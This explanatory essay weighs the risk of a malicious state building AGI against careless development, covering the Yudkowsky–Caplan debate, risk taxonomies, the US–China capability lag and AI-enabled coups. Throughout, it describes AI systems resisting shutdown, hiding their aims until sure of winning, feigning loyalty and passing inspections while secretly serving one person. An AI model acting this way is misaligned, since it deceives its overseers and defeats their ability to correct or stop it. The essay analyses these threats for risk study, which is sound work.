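# The Danger of a Malicious State Building AGI Compared with the Danger of Careless Development

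## The question and two early answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people do. The leading AI companies have declared it their goal. People who expect AGI to be dangerous tend to picture one of two scenarios. In one, a state with a violent ideology builds AGI, or seizes it from whoever did, and uses it to impose that ideology permanently by force. In the other, a developer with ordinary aims, such as profit or keeping up with a rival, builds AGI without adequate precautions or without understanding what it is building, and the system does things that nobody wanted. Either could end in catastrophe. Writers on AI disagreed about which to fear more long before AGI looked close, and two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan, gave nearly opposite answers.

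### The terms

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Many people who think about AGI expect superintelligence to come soon after it, because AI research is itself intellectual work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes how this might happen in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, written in late 2024. Training a system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, but its owner can then run many copies of it in parallel. If each copy were as good at AI research as a laboratory's best few people, the laboratory would gain the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated researchers. Bengio reports that some experts expect the move from AGI to superintelligence to take between a few months and a few years, but he adds that nobody can guarantee it will happen.

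An AI is aligned when it tries to do what its developer intends, whether or not the intention is good. If one AGI faithfully plans a vaccination campaign for a health ministry and another faithfully draws up arrest lists for a secret police, they are equally well aligned. A tyrant therefore has as much use for alignment as anyone else. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the word more broadly, writing of aligning machines with human values. In that sense, an AGI serving a tyrant would hardly count as aligned. The narrow sense is more useful here because it separates the question of whether the machine does what its makers want from the question of whether what they want is good.

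Control is a developer's ability to make its AGI serve the developer's aims and to correct or stop it. It overlaps with alignment but is not the same. A developer might control a badly aligned system for a while by catching its errors and switching it off in time, but this looks much harder with a superintelligence.

Loss of control means that AGI pursues aims nobody intended and people cannot stop it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, classes loss of control as a malfunction and puts malicious use in a separate category.

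Bengio argues that an autonomous system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it cannot reach the goal once somebody has turned it off. A system might therefore resist shutdown even if it is not malicious and its makers never asked it to survive. He adds that an operator could also give an AI the goal of self-preservation on purpose, and that some groups openly want AI to replace humanity.

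Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who discuss loss of control at length often never define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a deliberately broad definition under which people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence. They also observe that control is relative, so one group may have it while another in the same situation has lost it. If a regime's AGI obeys every order, the regime is firmly in control, even though the population may have lost nearly all control over its own life. This is not *loss of control* in the technical sense, because the AGI is doing what its owner intends.

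### Yudkowsky in 2004: intentions come later

Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) for the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper proposes, roughly, that a superintelligence should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky recounts that people occasionally asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that they would tile the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an.

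The joke rests on an argument from earlier in the essay, where Yudkowsky gives examples of well-meant designs that go wrong. If programmers tie an AI's goal to a reward button that they press whenever the AI pleases them, a powerful enough AI may fill the solar system with computer representations of ever larger reward totals. If they instead train it to make people smile, it may cover everything with microscopic smiley faces. In each case the AI pursues a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, and it is powerful enough for the difference to be fatal. Devout programmers who want a world under Islamic rule would have the same problem, and would end up with a great many small books and no surviving people.

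One technical premise of Yudkowsky's answer is that until somebody knows how to give a superintelligence the aims they have in mind, "it doesn't matter what the would-be designer of a superintelligence wants". He also thought that ruin requires much less understanding than success. A team can try out designs until something starts improving itself, without knowing why it works. Growing computing power makes this easier every year, but in his view it does not help with giving the system the right goal.

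His other premise is a forecast about who will build AGI first. Yudkowsky said he would worry about terrorists once he had finished worrying about brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers with venture capital, because "the academic and corporate researchers are far more likely to do it first".

The conclusion needs both premises. If only the forecast held, one could still argue that an extremist's AGI would be so much worse than a professor's that even a small chance of it should be our main fear. The technical premise rules out that argument because it makes the two outcomes the same. The builder's character then doesn't matter, only who is likely to build AGI first, and the forecast favours the careless. Yudkowsky also thought that people keep asking about al-Qaeda because arguing over who is wicked feels like progress to minds that evolved in tribes of two hundred, and is much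 more satisfying than working on a technical problem.

Four years later, Yudkowsky returned to the theme in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He described the default outcome as an unfriendly AI built by researchers with shallow insights. Such an AI improves itself haphazardly, and its goals shift until it becomes capable enough to make them permanent. He also wrote that good intentions are common and easy to have.

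Yudkowsky was arguing about what to worry about first, and did not claim that malice is harmless. He knew that his technical premise was conditional, and that once somebody has the method, what they want matters enormously. He called choosing a decent purpose a separate life-or-death problem, and explained that projects seldom fail at it only because they must first succeed at every earlier step. He compared this with revolutions, where most would-be revolutionaries never leave the café, and most of the revolutions that succeed go on to wreak havoc. He also imagined extremists competent enough to solve the technical problem themselves.

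Yudkowsky's 2004 forecast rested on comparing funded researchers with a weak competitor, a terrorist network in hiding. A government, by contrast, can pay for data centres, conscript scientists, or seize a company's work. His reply to the al-Qaeda question doesn't show that well-meaning researchers would beat a government, or that they would keep what they had built.

### Caplan in 2016: the danger is governments

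Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, was generally sceptical of predictions of doom. In a March post on the economics website Econlib (2016), he listed five forces that had so far greatly benefited people: industrialisation, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration. One can imagine each of them ending in disaster, and his example for computers was hostile AI. But Caplan argued that true disasters must be extremely rare, or humanity would already be extinct or back in the Stone Age. He thought anyone who feared one of these disasters but not the others should explain why. A commenter who signed as Koenfucius pointed out that until perhaps ten generations ago nobody had the technology to destroy humanity, so most of our record of survival required no luck and tells us little about the risk.

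Yudkowsky (2016) replied on the same site with a list of statements and asked Caplan which of them he denied:

- Intelligence can serve any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. Philosophers of AI call this the orthogonality thesis.
- An AI need not hate people in order to harm them. His standard example is a paperclip maximiser, a machine that wants only to make paperclips and has a use for the atoms in our bodies. Such a machine would also want more resources and more intelligence, and would hide its aims until it was nearly sure of winning. This is instrumental convergence: very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.
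- AIs may gain in capability very rapidly, or end up with a very large lead in capability, or both.
- Taken together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem that somebody has to solve.

He also gave reasons to think the problem was hard. Superhuman intelligence strains a design far more than ordinary software does, much as a rocket launch strains materials more than a bridge does. After a critical failure, engineers may be unable to reach the system to repair it, as with a probe on its way to Neptune. And as in cryptography, if something does go wrong, an intelligence may be searching for holes in the defences. Yet he thought people building towards AGI were taking less care than engineers take over an ordinary bridge. They talked a little about keeping the bridge in the correct hands, but not about how strong the steel had to be. He had made the same argument in 2004, using the Qur'an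 instead of a bridge.

Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and he agreed with the statement about instrumental convergence. He rejected rapid capability gain, siding with Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated the point with Yudkowsky. He complained that "possibility" was too weak a word to test, and wanted a probability and a time frame. He also rejected the conclusion. Since no creature is automatically nice, humans included, the lack of a guarantee seemed to him a flimsy reason to worry. To reach the conclusion, he argued, Yudkowsky would need the stronger premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice".

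Caplan did find this stronger premise plausible, "though only because many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose". It didn't frighten him much, because un-nice governments already exist and he found un-nice AIs no scarier. A bigger role for AI in nuclear politics even made him a little less worried, given how much human error and passion had mattered there.

Yudkowsky replied in the first comment under the post. He conceded that only probabilities matter, but declined to name a year for AGI because, he said, nobody has good knowledge of that. He then asked where Caplan disagreed. Did Caplan think a paperclip maximiser would be harmless even if it were smarter than us? Did he think one of roughly human intelligence would be harmless, and that such machines would never become much smarter? Or did he think AGIs that un-nice were improbable unless governments deliberately made them so?

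The question is fair, because Caplan's concessions are hard to reconcile with his conclusion. Another commenter, John, argued within hours that if nearly any goal can lead a machine to harm people, dangerous machines should be easy to make by accident, and a malevolent government would be unnecessary. Caplan could answer that he rejects rapid capability gain, and that a hostile machine of modest ability may be a nuisance people can deal with. A remark he made to the news site Vox in 2017, which the economist Scott Sumner quoted on Econlib, suggests a second answer. Caplan said that AI, "like domesticated animals, is designed to serve the interests of the creators", that in North Korean hands it would be frightening in the way that North Korean missiles are, and that stories of AI turning on mankind were "just paranoid". This assumes that designing a machine to serve you is enough to make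 it do so, which Yudkowsky denied. Sumner was not reassured, and pointed out that threats of retaliation can deter even a very bad government but not a lone fanatic who is willing to die.

The two men bet on it. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The bet is a poor measure of either man's confidence, because for Caplan it works much like a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, which the borrower repays unless the world ends. It also covers only one of the two dangers, since Caplan would still collect if a dictatorship used a perfectly obedient AGI to enslave everyone by 2029.

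### Four disagreements of fact

Yudkowsky and Caplan disagree almost entirely about facts and predictions, not values. Neither wants a solar system filled with smiley faces or a world ruled by North Korea. Their factual disagreements can be considered separately, because a person may agree with Yudkowsky on one and Caplan on another.

Caplan and Yudkowsky disagree most about whether a developer can control AGI. If Caplan is right that a machine reliably serves whoever builds it, the al-Qaeda programmers would get the world they wanted, and the builder's intentions would be the main concern. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence serve anyone, Caplan's un-nice governments could not get what they want from it either, and a regime that set out to build an instrument of terror would be one more developer that does not understand its own machine. In intermediate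 cases, where some developers keep control and others do not, it would matter a great deal which ones keep it.

Yudkowsky and Caplan hardly engaged each other on the separate question of who will build AGI first. Yudkowsky made a forecast about researchers and terrorists. Caplan expected many governments to make un-nice AIs but offered no view on whether any of them would be ahead of the companies. Everything he wrote about governments is consistent with a careless firm building AGI years before any of them.

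Caplan's comparison with missiles assumes that a state with an obedient AGI would go on behaving much as states of its kind do now, with rivals able to deter it. Bengio gives a reason to doubt this. Whoever sets the goals of a superintelligence might gain enough scientific, military and political strength to stop anyone else from building one, which would leave no rival able to deter them. A state able to dominate others would not necessarily do so, but there is historical evidence of how ideological states behave when nothing restrains them.

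The last disagreement is over how bad each outcome would be. Yudkowsky treated the extremist's failure and the professor's failure as the same outcome, which is reasonable if both kill everyone. Caplan treated a government with un-nice AI as no worse than an un-nice government. In these exchanges, neither man compared human extinction caused by a mistake with a tyranny that has the means to last, though choosing between the two dangers requires that comparison.

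## Separating malice from carelessness

Yudkowsky expected carelessness from universities and companies, and Caplan expected malice from governments. But governments can be careless too. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, predicted that his country's national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) quotes him and also warns that a company in control of powerful AI could gain enough political influence to drown out the voices of citizens. We therefore can't infer what a developer wants AGI for, or how careful it has been, from whether it is a state or a company.

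Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats such questions as separate dimensions of a risk, including whether anybody intends the harm, whether a human or an AI causes it, and whether the AI does damage by succeeding or failing at something. Chin matches precautions to each answer. He lists customer identity checks and stronger security against intentional harm, and accountability and the study of past failures against unintentional harm. He does not distinguish states from companies, but that distinction can easily be added as another dimension. The examples in this grid are imaginary.

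| Developer and aim | Adequate care | Inadequate care |
|---|---|---|
| State seeking domination | A dictatorship tests its AGI for years, then uses it to make one-party rule permanent and to subdue its neighbours. | A dictatorship rushes out an AGI to crush a revolt, and the system escapes its control. |
| State with ordinary aims | A government builds AGI for defence and medicine, and waits until independent inspectors approve it. | A defence ministry, afraid of a rival, puts an untested AGI in charge of its missiles. |
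| Company seeking domination | A founder secretly makes a well-tested AGI loyal to himself and uses it to take over the government. | A founder tries the same with a system that only pretends to be loyal. |
| Company with ordinary aims | A company holds back a profitable AGI until outside auditors understand how it behaves. | A company releases an AGI it does not understand, to beat a competitor's launch. |

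The first row covers malicious state development, and the right-hand cells of the two rows with ordinary aims cover careless development. A company that seeks domination fits neither category, although a company strong enough to rule a country would in effect be its government.

Care is the hardest of these to judge, because nobody knows in advance how much will be enough. If Yudkowsky was right that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence its aims, every developer is careless for now, however hard it tries, and the table's column for adequate care is empty.

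### Three kinds of carelessness

A careless developer may not know the danger, may know of it and neglect it, or may know of it and still cut precautions to keep up with a rival. The usual division of AI catastrophes into accidents and misuse hides these differences, as Krueger (2023) complains in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk, the risk of losing humanity's whole future). Krueger, an AI researcher, expects negligent and reckless deployment. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

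A developer who does not know the danger needs evidence of it. Yudkowsky's researchers with shallow insights are an example. Better tests, tools for seeing what goes on inside a model, and honest reports of other people's failures would help them. Penalties do less, since a developer who does not believe in a danger has little reason to expect a fine.

Neglect needs different treatment, because the developer already has the evidence and leaves others to bear the harm. *TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (2023) calls this willful indifference, in which an AI's creators do harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to be legally liable for what their AIs do, which would push them to buy insurance and charge prices that reflect the risk. But liability applies only after the harm, and a catastrophe that kills everyone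 would leave nobody to sue. Somebody with the power to stop the developer would therefore have to inspect it beforehand.

Evidence and penalties do little to stop rivals from taking risks. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who believe they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AIs if they give their weapons more autonomy, and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they don't. Leaders who regard defeat as the end of their nation may accept the 10 per cent, even if it means human extinction. They already understand the danger, and penalizing only them would let their enemy win. They need a rule that binds both sides. A legislature can impose such a rule on competing companies within one country, but no authority stands above rival states, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) point out in *Thinking About Risks From AI*.

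Zwetsloot and Dafoe also give an example of how easily outsiders can mistake one kind of carelessness for another. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its brittle vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit.

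Sorting developers by their state of mind has a drawback. Rob Bensinger, in a comment on Krueger's post, predicted that a researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" will notice that she doesn't feel reckless at work and conclude that the warning is meant for somebody else. He preferred to focus on the AI itself. That seems like good advice for engineers, but a government choosing between funding research, writing a liability law and negotiating a treaty still needs to know why developers are careless.

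### Published classifications

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by the cause. The cause may be people acting on purpose or by mistake, the AI's environment, or the AI changing itself. Yampolskiy called deliberate malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, which is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's view. One of his reasons was that sceptics can always say a predicted accident depends on details of design and may never happen, but they can't say this of an AI built to be dangerous. Another was that a malevolent designer can deliberately include every fault that other people introduce by accident.

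*TASRA* criticizes Yampolskiy for assuming that an AI's creators share a single intention. That assumption may fail for a state project, where the leader may want conquest, the generals may want to deter an enemy, and the engineers may want to avoid prison.

By 2019 most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division considers only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system malfunctions. They added a third category, structure, which covers the incentives and competition that surround a technology and that the technology itself can change. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe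 pair each kind of risk with a different response. They would address misuse by changing a bad actor's motives or access, accidents by making engineers more competent or cautious, and structural risks through collective norms and institutions.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide AI risks into four categories: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks (accidents caused by complex systems and weak safety culture) and rogue AIs. They cite Yampolskiy and describe the respective causes as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal. These causes match Yampolskiy's only loosely. Yampolskiy's environmental causes are oddities such as an AI decoded from an alien radio signal, or a cosmic ray that flips the wrong bit in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues instead mean competition between companies and between armies, which has no category of its own in Yampolskiy's scheme.

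A newer classification, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), divides AGI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Its main defence against misuse is to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them, through security, restricted access and monitoring. This defence relies on the developer being trustworthy and the threat coming from outside, so it doesn't protect against a malicious developer, whose own staff run the security.

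### Four hard cases

None of these authors discusses all four of the cases below, so some of the placements rest only on their definitions.

| Case | Yampolskiy | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious state loses control of its AGI | On purpose | Accident | Rogue AI |
| A state sincerely thinks its ideology benevolent | By mistake | Misuse | Malicious use |
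| A state seizes a company's model | On purpose | Misuse | Organisational risk, then malicious use |
| An elected government turns on its citizens | On purpose | Misuse | Malicious use |

**A malicious state loses control.** Suppose a regime builds AGI to wipe out a minority, and the AGI kills everyone, the regime included. In the same discussion under Krueger's post, Bensinger proposed classing a would-be dictator who fails at alignment with the accidents, because what he wanted makes no difference if he can't get it. This rule, which follows Yudkowsky's reply to the al-Qaeda question, describes the outcome well but is a poor guide to prevention. Either keeping AGI away from the regime or giving its engineers a working alignment method could have prevented the disaster, but with the second the regime would still have killed the minority. Progress in alignment would turn an ordinary company's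 failure into a success that most people would welcome, but it would also let this regime carry out the atrocity it had planned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly do increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

A state may sincerely think its ideology is benevolent. Yampolskiy's example is an AI that the Islamic State correctly builds to enforce Sharia law. He classifies it as a mistake, along with an AI that the West correctly builds to enforce liberal democracy, because each works as its makers intended and the other side would call it malevolent. This treats both sides evenly, but it would leave very little under malice, since few persecutors think of themselves as wicked. A more useful test is whether they intend what they do to their victims. An official who sends unbelievers to a camp to save their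 souls intends to imprison them, but one who starves a province with a farm policy he expected to feed it does not intend the famine. Mao's Great Leap Forward involved both intended and unintended harm.

When a state seizes a company's model, whether by stealing it or by taking over the company by law, two parties are involved and only one of them means harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar chain of events, in which a race leads a company to save money on security, the model leaks, and somebody malicious gets hold of it. The person who ends up with the model is malicious, but better security at the company might have been the cheapest way to stop them. We therefore can't tell from a count of malicious catastrophes who was best placed to prevent them.

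**An elected government turns on its citizens.** The government may have had ordinary aims when it built its AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that surveillance meant to stop terrorists could grow into entrenched totalitarian rule, because AI would let a small group watch a whole population without millions of willing officials. Whether this is malice depends on the government's aim when it does the harm, not its aim when it built the system.

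*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that nobody has to plan. A state funded by taxes on AI profits rather than on its citizens' labour has little incentive to represent them, and companies that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that keep people in charge. Officials who use their new independence from citizens to lock up the opposition are malicious. But if people everywhere lose their influence without anyone intending it, the cause is closer to carelessness, though it is spread over so many firms and governments that no single developer is to blame.

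### The counting rule

From here on, a catastrophe counts as malicious if someone intended the harm and as careless if nobody did. A malicious project that loses control of its AGI is a separate category, because the project has a malicious motive but fails in the same way a careless one does.

Someone intends a harm, in this sense, if they want it for its own sake or choose it as a means to something else. Expecting it is not enough. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of risks from published classifications, uses a broader definition, under which a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Suppose a company director thinks that his AGI will probably kill millions of people and launches it anyway for the money. The deaths are intentional under the broader definition, but under the narrower one he is careless in the worst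 way, because he knew the danger and neglected it.

The rule still gives some odd results. Steven Byrnes, another commenter on Krueger's post, imagined two countries that each order an AGI to win a war, accepting that enemies and bystanders will die. Together, the two AGIs kill everyone. Under the rule, the extinction counts as careless because neither government meant to end humanity, even though both meant to kill people.

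The choice of rule can also decide which danger looks greater, so two people who agree about what happens in every catastrophe could still reach opposite conclusions. In a hypothetical set of ten equally likely catastrophes, a developer with ordinary aims loses control in four, a malicious state keeps control and gets what it wants in three, and a malicious state loses control in three. Bensinger's rule counts seven as careless and three as malicious, while a rule based on the builder's motive counts four as careless and six as malicious.

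Slattery and colleagues sorted 1,480 risks from published lists and found that 35 per cent described intentional harm, 35 per cent described unintentional harm, and about 30 per cent left the intention unclear. These shares reflect how often authors list a risk, not how likely it is. Assigning all the unclear entries to one side would turn the tie into a majority of about 65 to 35.

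## Who is likely to build AGI first

Yudkowsky's forecast that researchers would build AGI before terrorists do has held up so far. The rival that matters now is a government, and China is the only foreign country with developers close to the leading American companies.

A state can come first by building AGI, by controlling a company that builds it, or by taking over somebody else's project in time to decide what the first AGI does. For each route, the chance that a malicious state comes first can be estimated by multiplying the chance that a state gets AGI that way before anyone else can use it by the chance that the people in charge would use it to impose an ideology or permanent rule by force. The second factor matters a great deal, because a Chinese company could build AGI first and sell it as office software, and an American president could take over an American company's AGI and refuse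 to leave office.

### The American lead

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months in that time, with a range of four to fourteen. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Epoch's gap was six to seven months and might grow to nine. He gave scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot.

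A lag of seven months means the best Chinese models now do about as well as the best American models did seven months ago. The index covers only models that outsiders can test. If an American company kept its strongest system in-house to speed up its research, its real lead would be longer than the index shows, and a secret Chinese system would make it shorter. The lag is also a poor guide to how much a leader could do with the time. Seven months might be enough to get from AGI to superintelligence, on the faster forecasts that Bengio reports, but if the leaders got stuck just short of AGI, the followers would catch up.

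The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar lag when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. It placed the model about eight months behind the frontier across five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests, since V4 Pro did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private one that its developers could not have prepared for. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

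In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only how well models attack computer systems, and compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The two open models it reported on, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are both Chinese, and they trailed by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and says the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed American models made in April. Epoch AI also publishes an open-weight lag, which has averaged four months since January 2026. This is different from the Chinese lag because it leaves out any Chinese model whose developer keeps the weights private.

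Other reports put the countries almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives a performance gap of 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index, and state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 per cent. These figures are consistent with a lag of several months. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one mathematics competition and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but the competition was too easy to separate them. On the private software test, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times DeepSeek's.

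The best evidence that China has matched the United States in AI came in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of tests on building web pages. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute had concluded that China had caught up. A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a joint test of the model's hacking abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit a flaw in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models succeeded in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an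 average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. This was a small set of tests in one field. But AGI has to do nearly all intellectual work well, so a model's weak subjects are better evidence of its distance from AGI than its best one is.

### Chips, money and following

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Yet Chinese laboratories lag by only six or seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes this short lag to the advantages of following American laboratories. The Chinese laboratories learn which methods work, train on the answers of American models, and obtain American chips. The article estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14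 months behind.

Copying the leader's results helps a Chinese company keep up, but if it caught up, it would have fewer results left to copy and would have to make its own advances with far less computing power. Overtaking the leader is therefore probably harder than one would expect from a seven-month lag.

The supply of chips could change this. Ahmed describes tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and Huawei's efforts to supply a domestic substitute. Washington has also loosened some controls, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. A war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would suddenly disrupt the American companies' supply.

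### Does Beijing want AGI?

China's best-known official plans are about leading in AI and spreading it through the economy, neither of which requires building AGI. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets, including over 70 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2027.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that Beijing does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to build it first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

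American officials talk about a race with China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so every month counted. These statements are good evidence of what Americans want or fear, but little evidence of what China plans. Rendall and colleagues point out that company executives who warn about China often also want lighter regulation. Qian adds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many claims that China is catching up are based on its ambitions rather than its achievements.

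The distribution of money and chips also looks unlike a state crash programme. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global. Private investment excludes state funds, so it is a poor measure of what Beijing spends. But a government that wanted AGI above all else would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one project, and China's are spread across Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and several start-ups. Most of these companies also let anyone download their best models, which would be an odd way to seek a lasting lead. The German broadcaster DW attributes their move to open models partly to American chip restrictions, so the practice might end if chips became plentiful.

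Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to artificial superintelligence. If a Chinese company came close to building AGI, the Communist Party could quickly get involved, and the company could hardly refuse. Public behaviour is also weak evidence about secret plans. A secret programme is possible, but it would need a large number of chips that the rest of the Chinese industry badly wants.

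Other authoritarian states are much further behind. No Russian model is near the top in any of these comparisons. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15 per cent, with Russia and all other countries sharing the remaining 10 per cent. The Gulf monarchies can afford more chips than Russia, but they buy them from American companies and need the US government's permission.

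### Taking AGI from its builder

A government that can't win the research race may still take the winner's work. The simplest way is to nationalise a company on its own territory. In a democracy, the courts may block this. When President Truman seized America's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. A Chinese court would be unlikely to rule against the Communist Party. Military requisition is a milder step. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, an American president can make companies fill defence orders before others, which might let the armed forces use a model without the government owning the firm. Neither step is malicious in itself, but both would leave fewer people with access to AGI.

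Foreign governments would have to steal AGI. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them and has suitable chips can run the model. The owner would still have the original, so the thief could at best catch up. The thief's computing power would also limit how many copies it could run. If the 16-to-1 ratio in computing power between the two projects held, the thief could run only 10,000 copies while the owner ran 160,000.

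Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Distillation alone can't put the copier first, since it requires an existing model to query, and it doesn't work if a company keeps its AGI to itself. But both theft and distillation can shorten the lag, and a follower two months behind needs much less luck to overtake the leader than one seven months behind.

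### Coups with AI

A malicious state could also arise inside the country that builds AGI first. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI projects could use AI to seize power. Summarising their argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that a leader might create an AI workforce that is "singularly loyal" to one person, perhaps in ways that are hard to detect, and that this workforce might control armies of robots and drones.

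Coups have always needed helpers. A president who loses an election and wants to stay in office needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and enough of them may refuse. A constitution depends on those refusals when somebody powerful ignores it. If AI can do the soldiers' and officials' work, their refusal no longer stops a coup, in old and stable democracies as well as in weak ones. An engineer's secret loyalty to his employer could matter just as much if the employer sold AI systems to the government, and those systems passed every inspection but later obeyed the employer.

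The plotters would still need AI that reliably obeyed them, and somebody would first have to put it in charge of weapons and government offices. Rival companies with comparable systems might help their opponents. But the danger doesn't depend on China, and an American lead doesn't reduce it. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

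### Does being first matter?

Being first matters most if AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The argument for expecting one is that AGI would speed up research, including AI research, so a small lead would grow. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. At that rate, seven months would bring nearly six years of ordinary progress. Some analysts fear that a state so far ahead could find and destroy a rival's missile submarines, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

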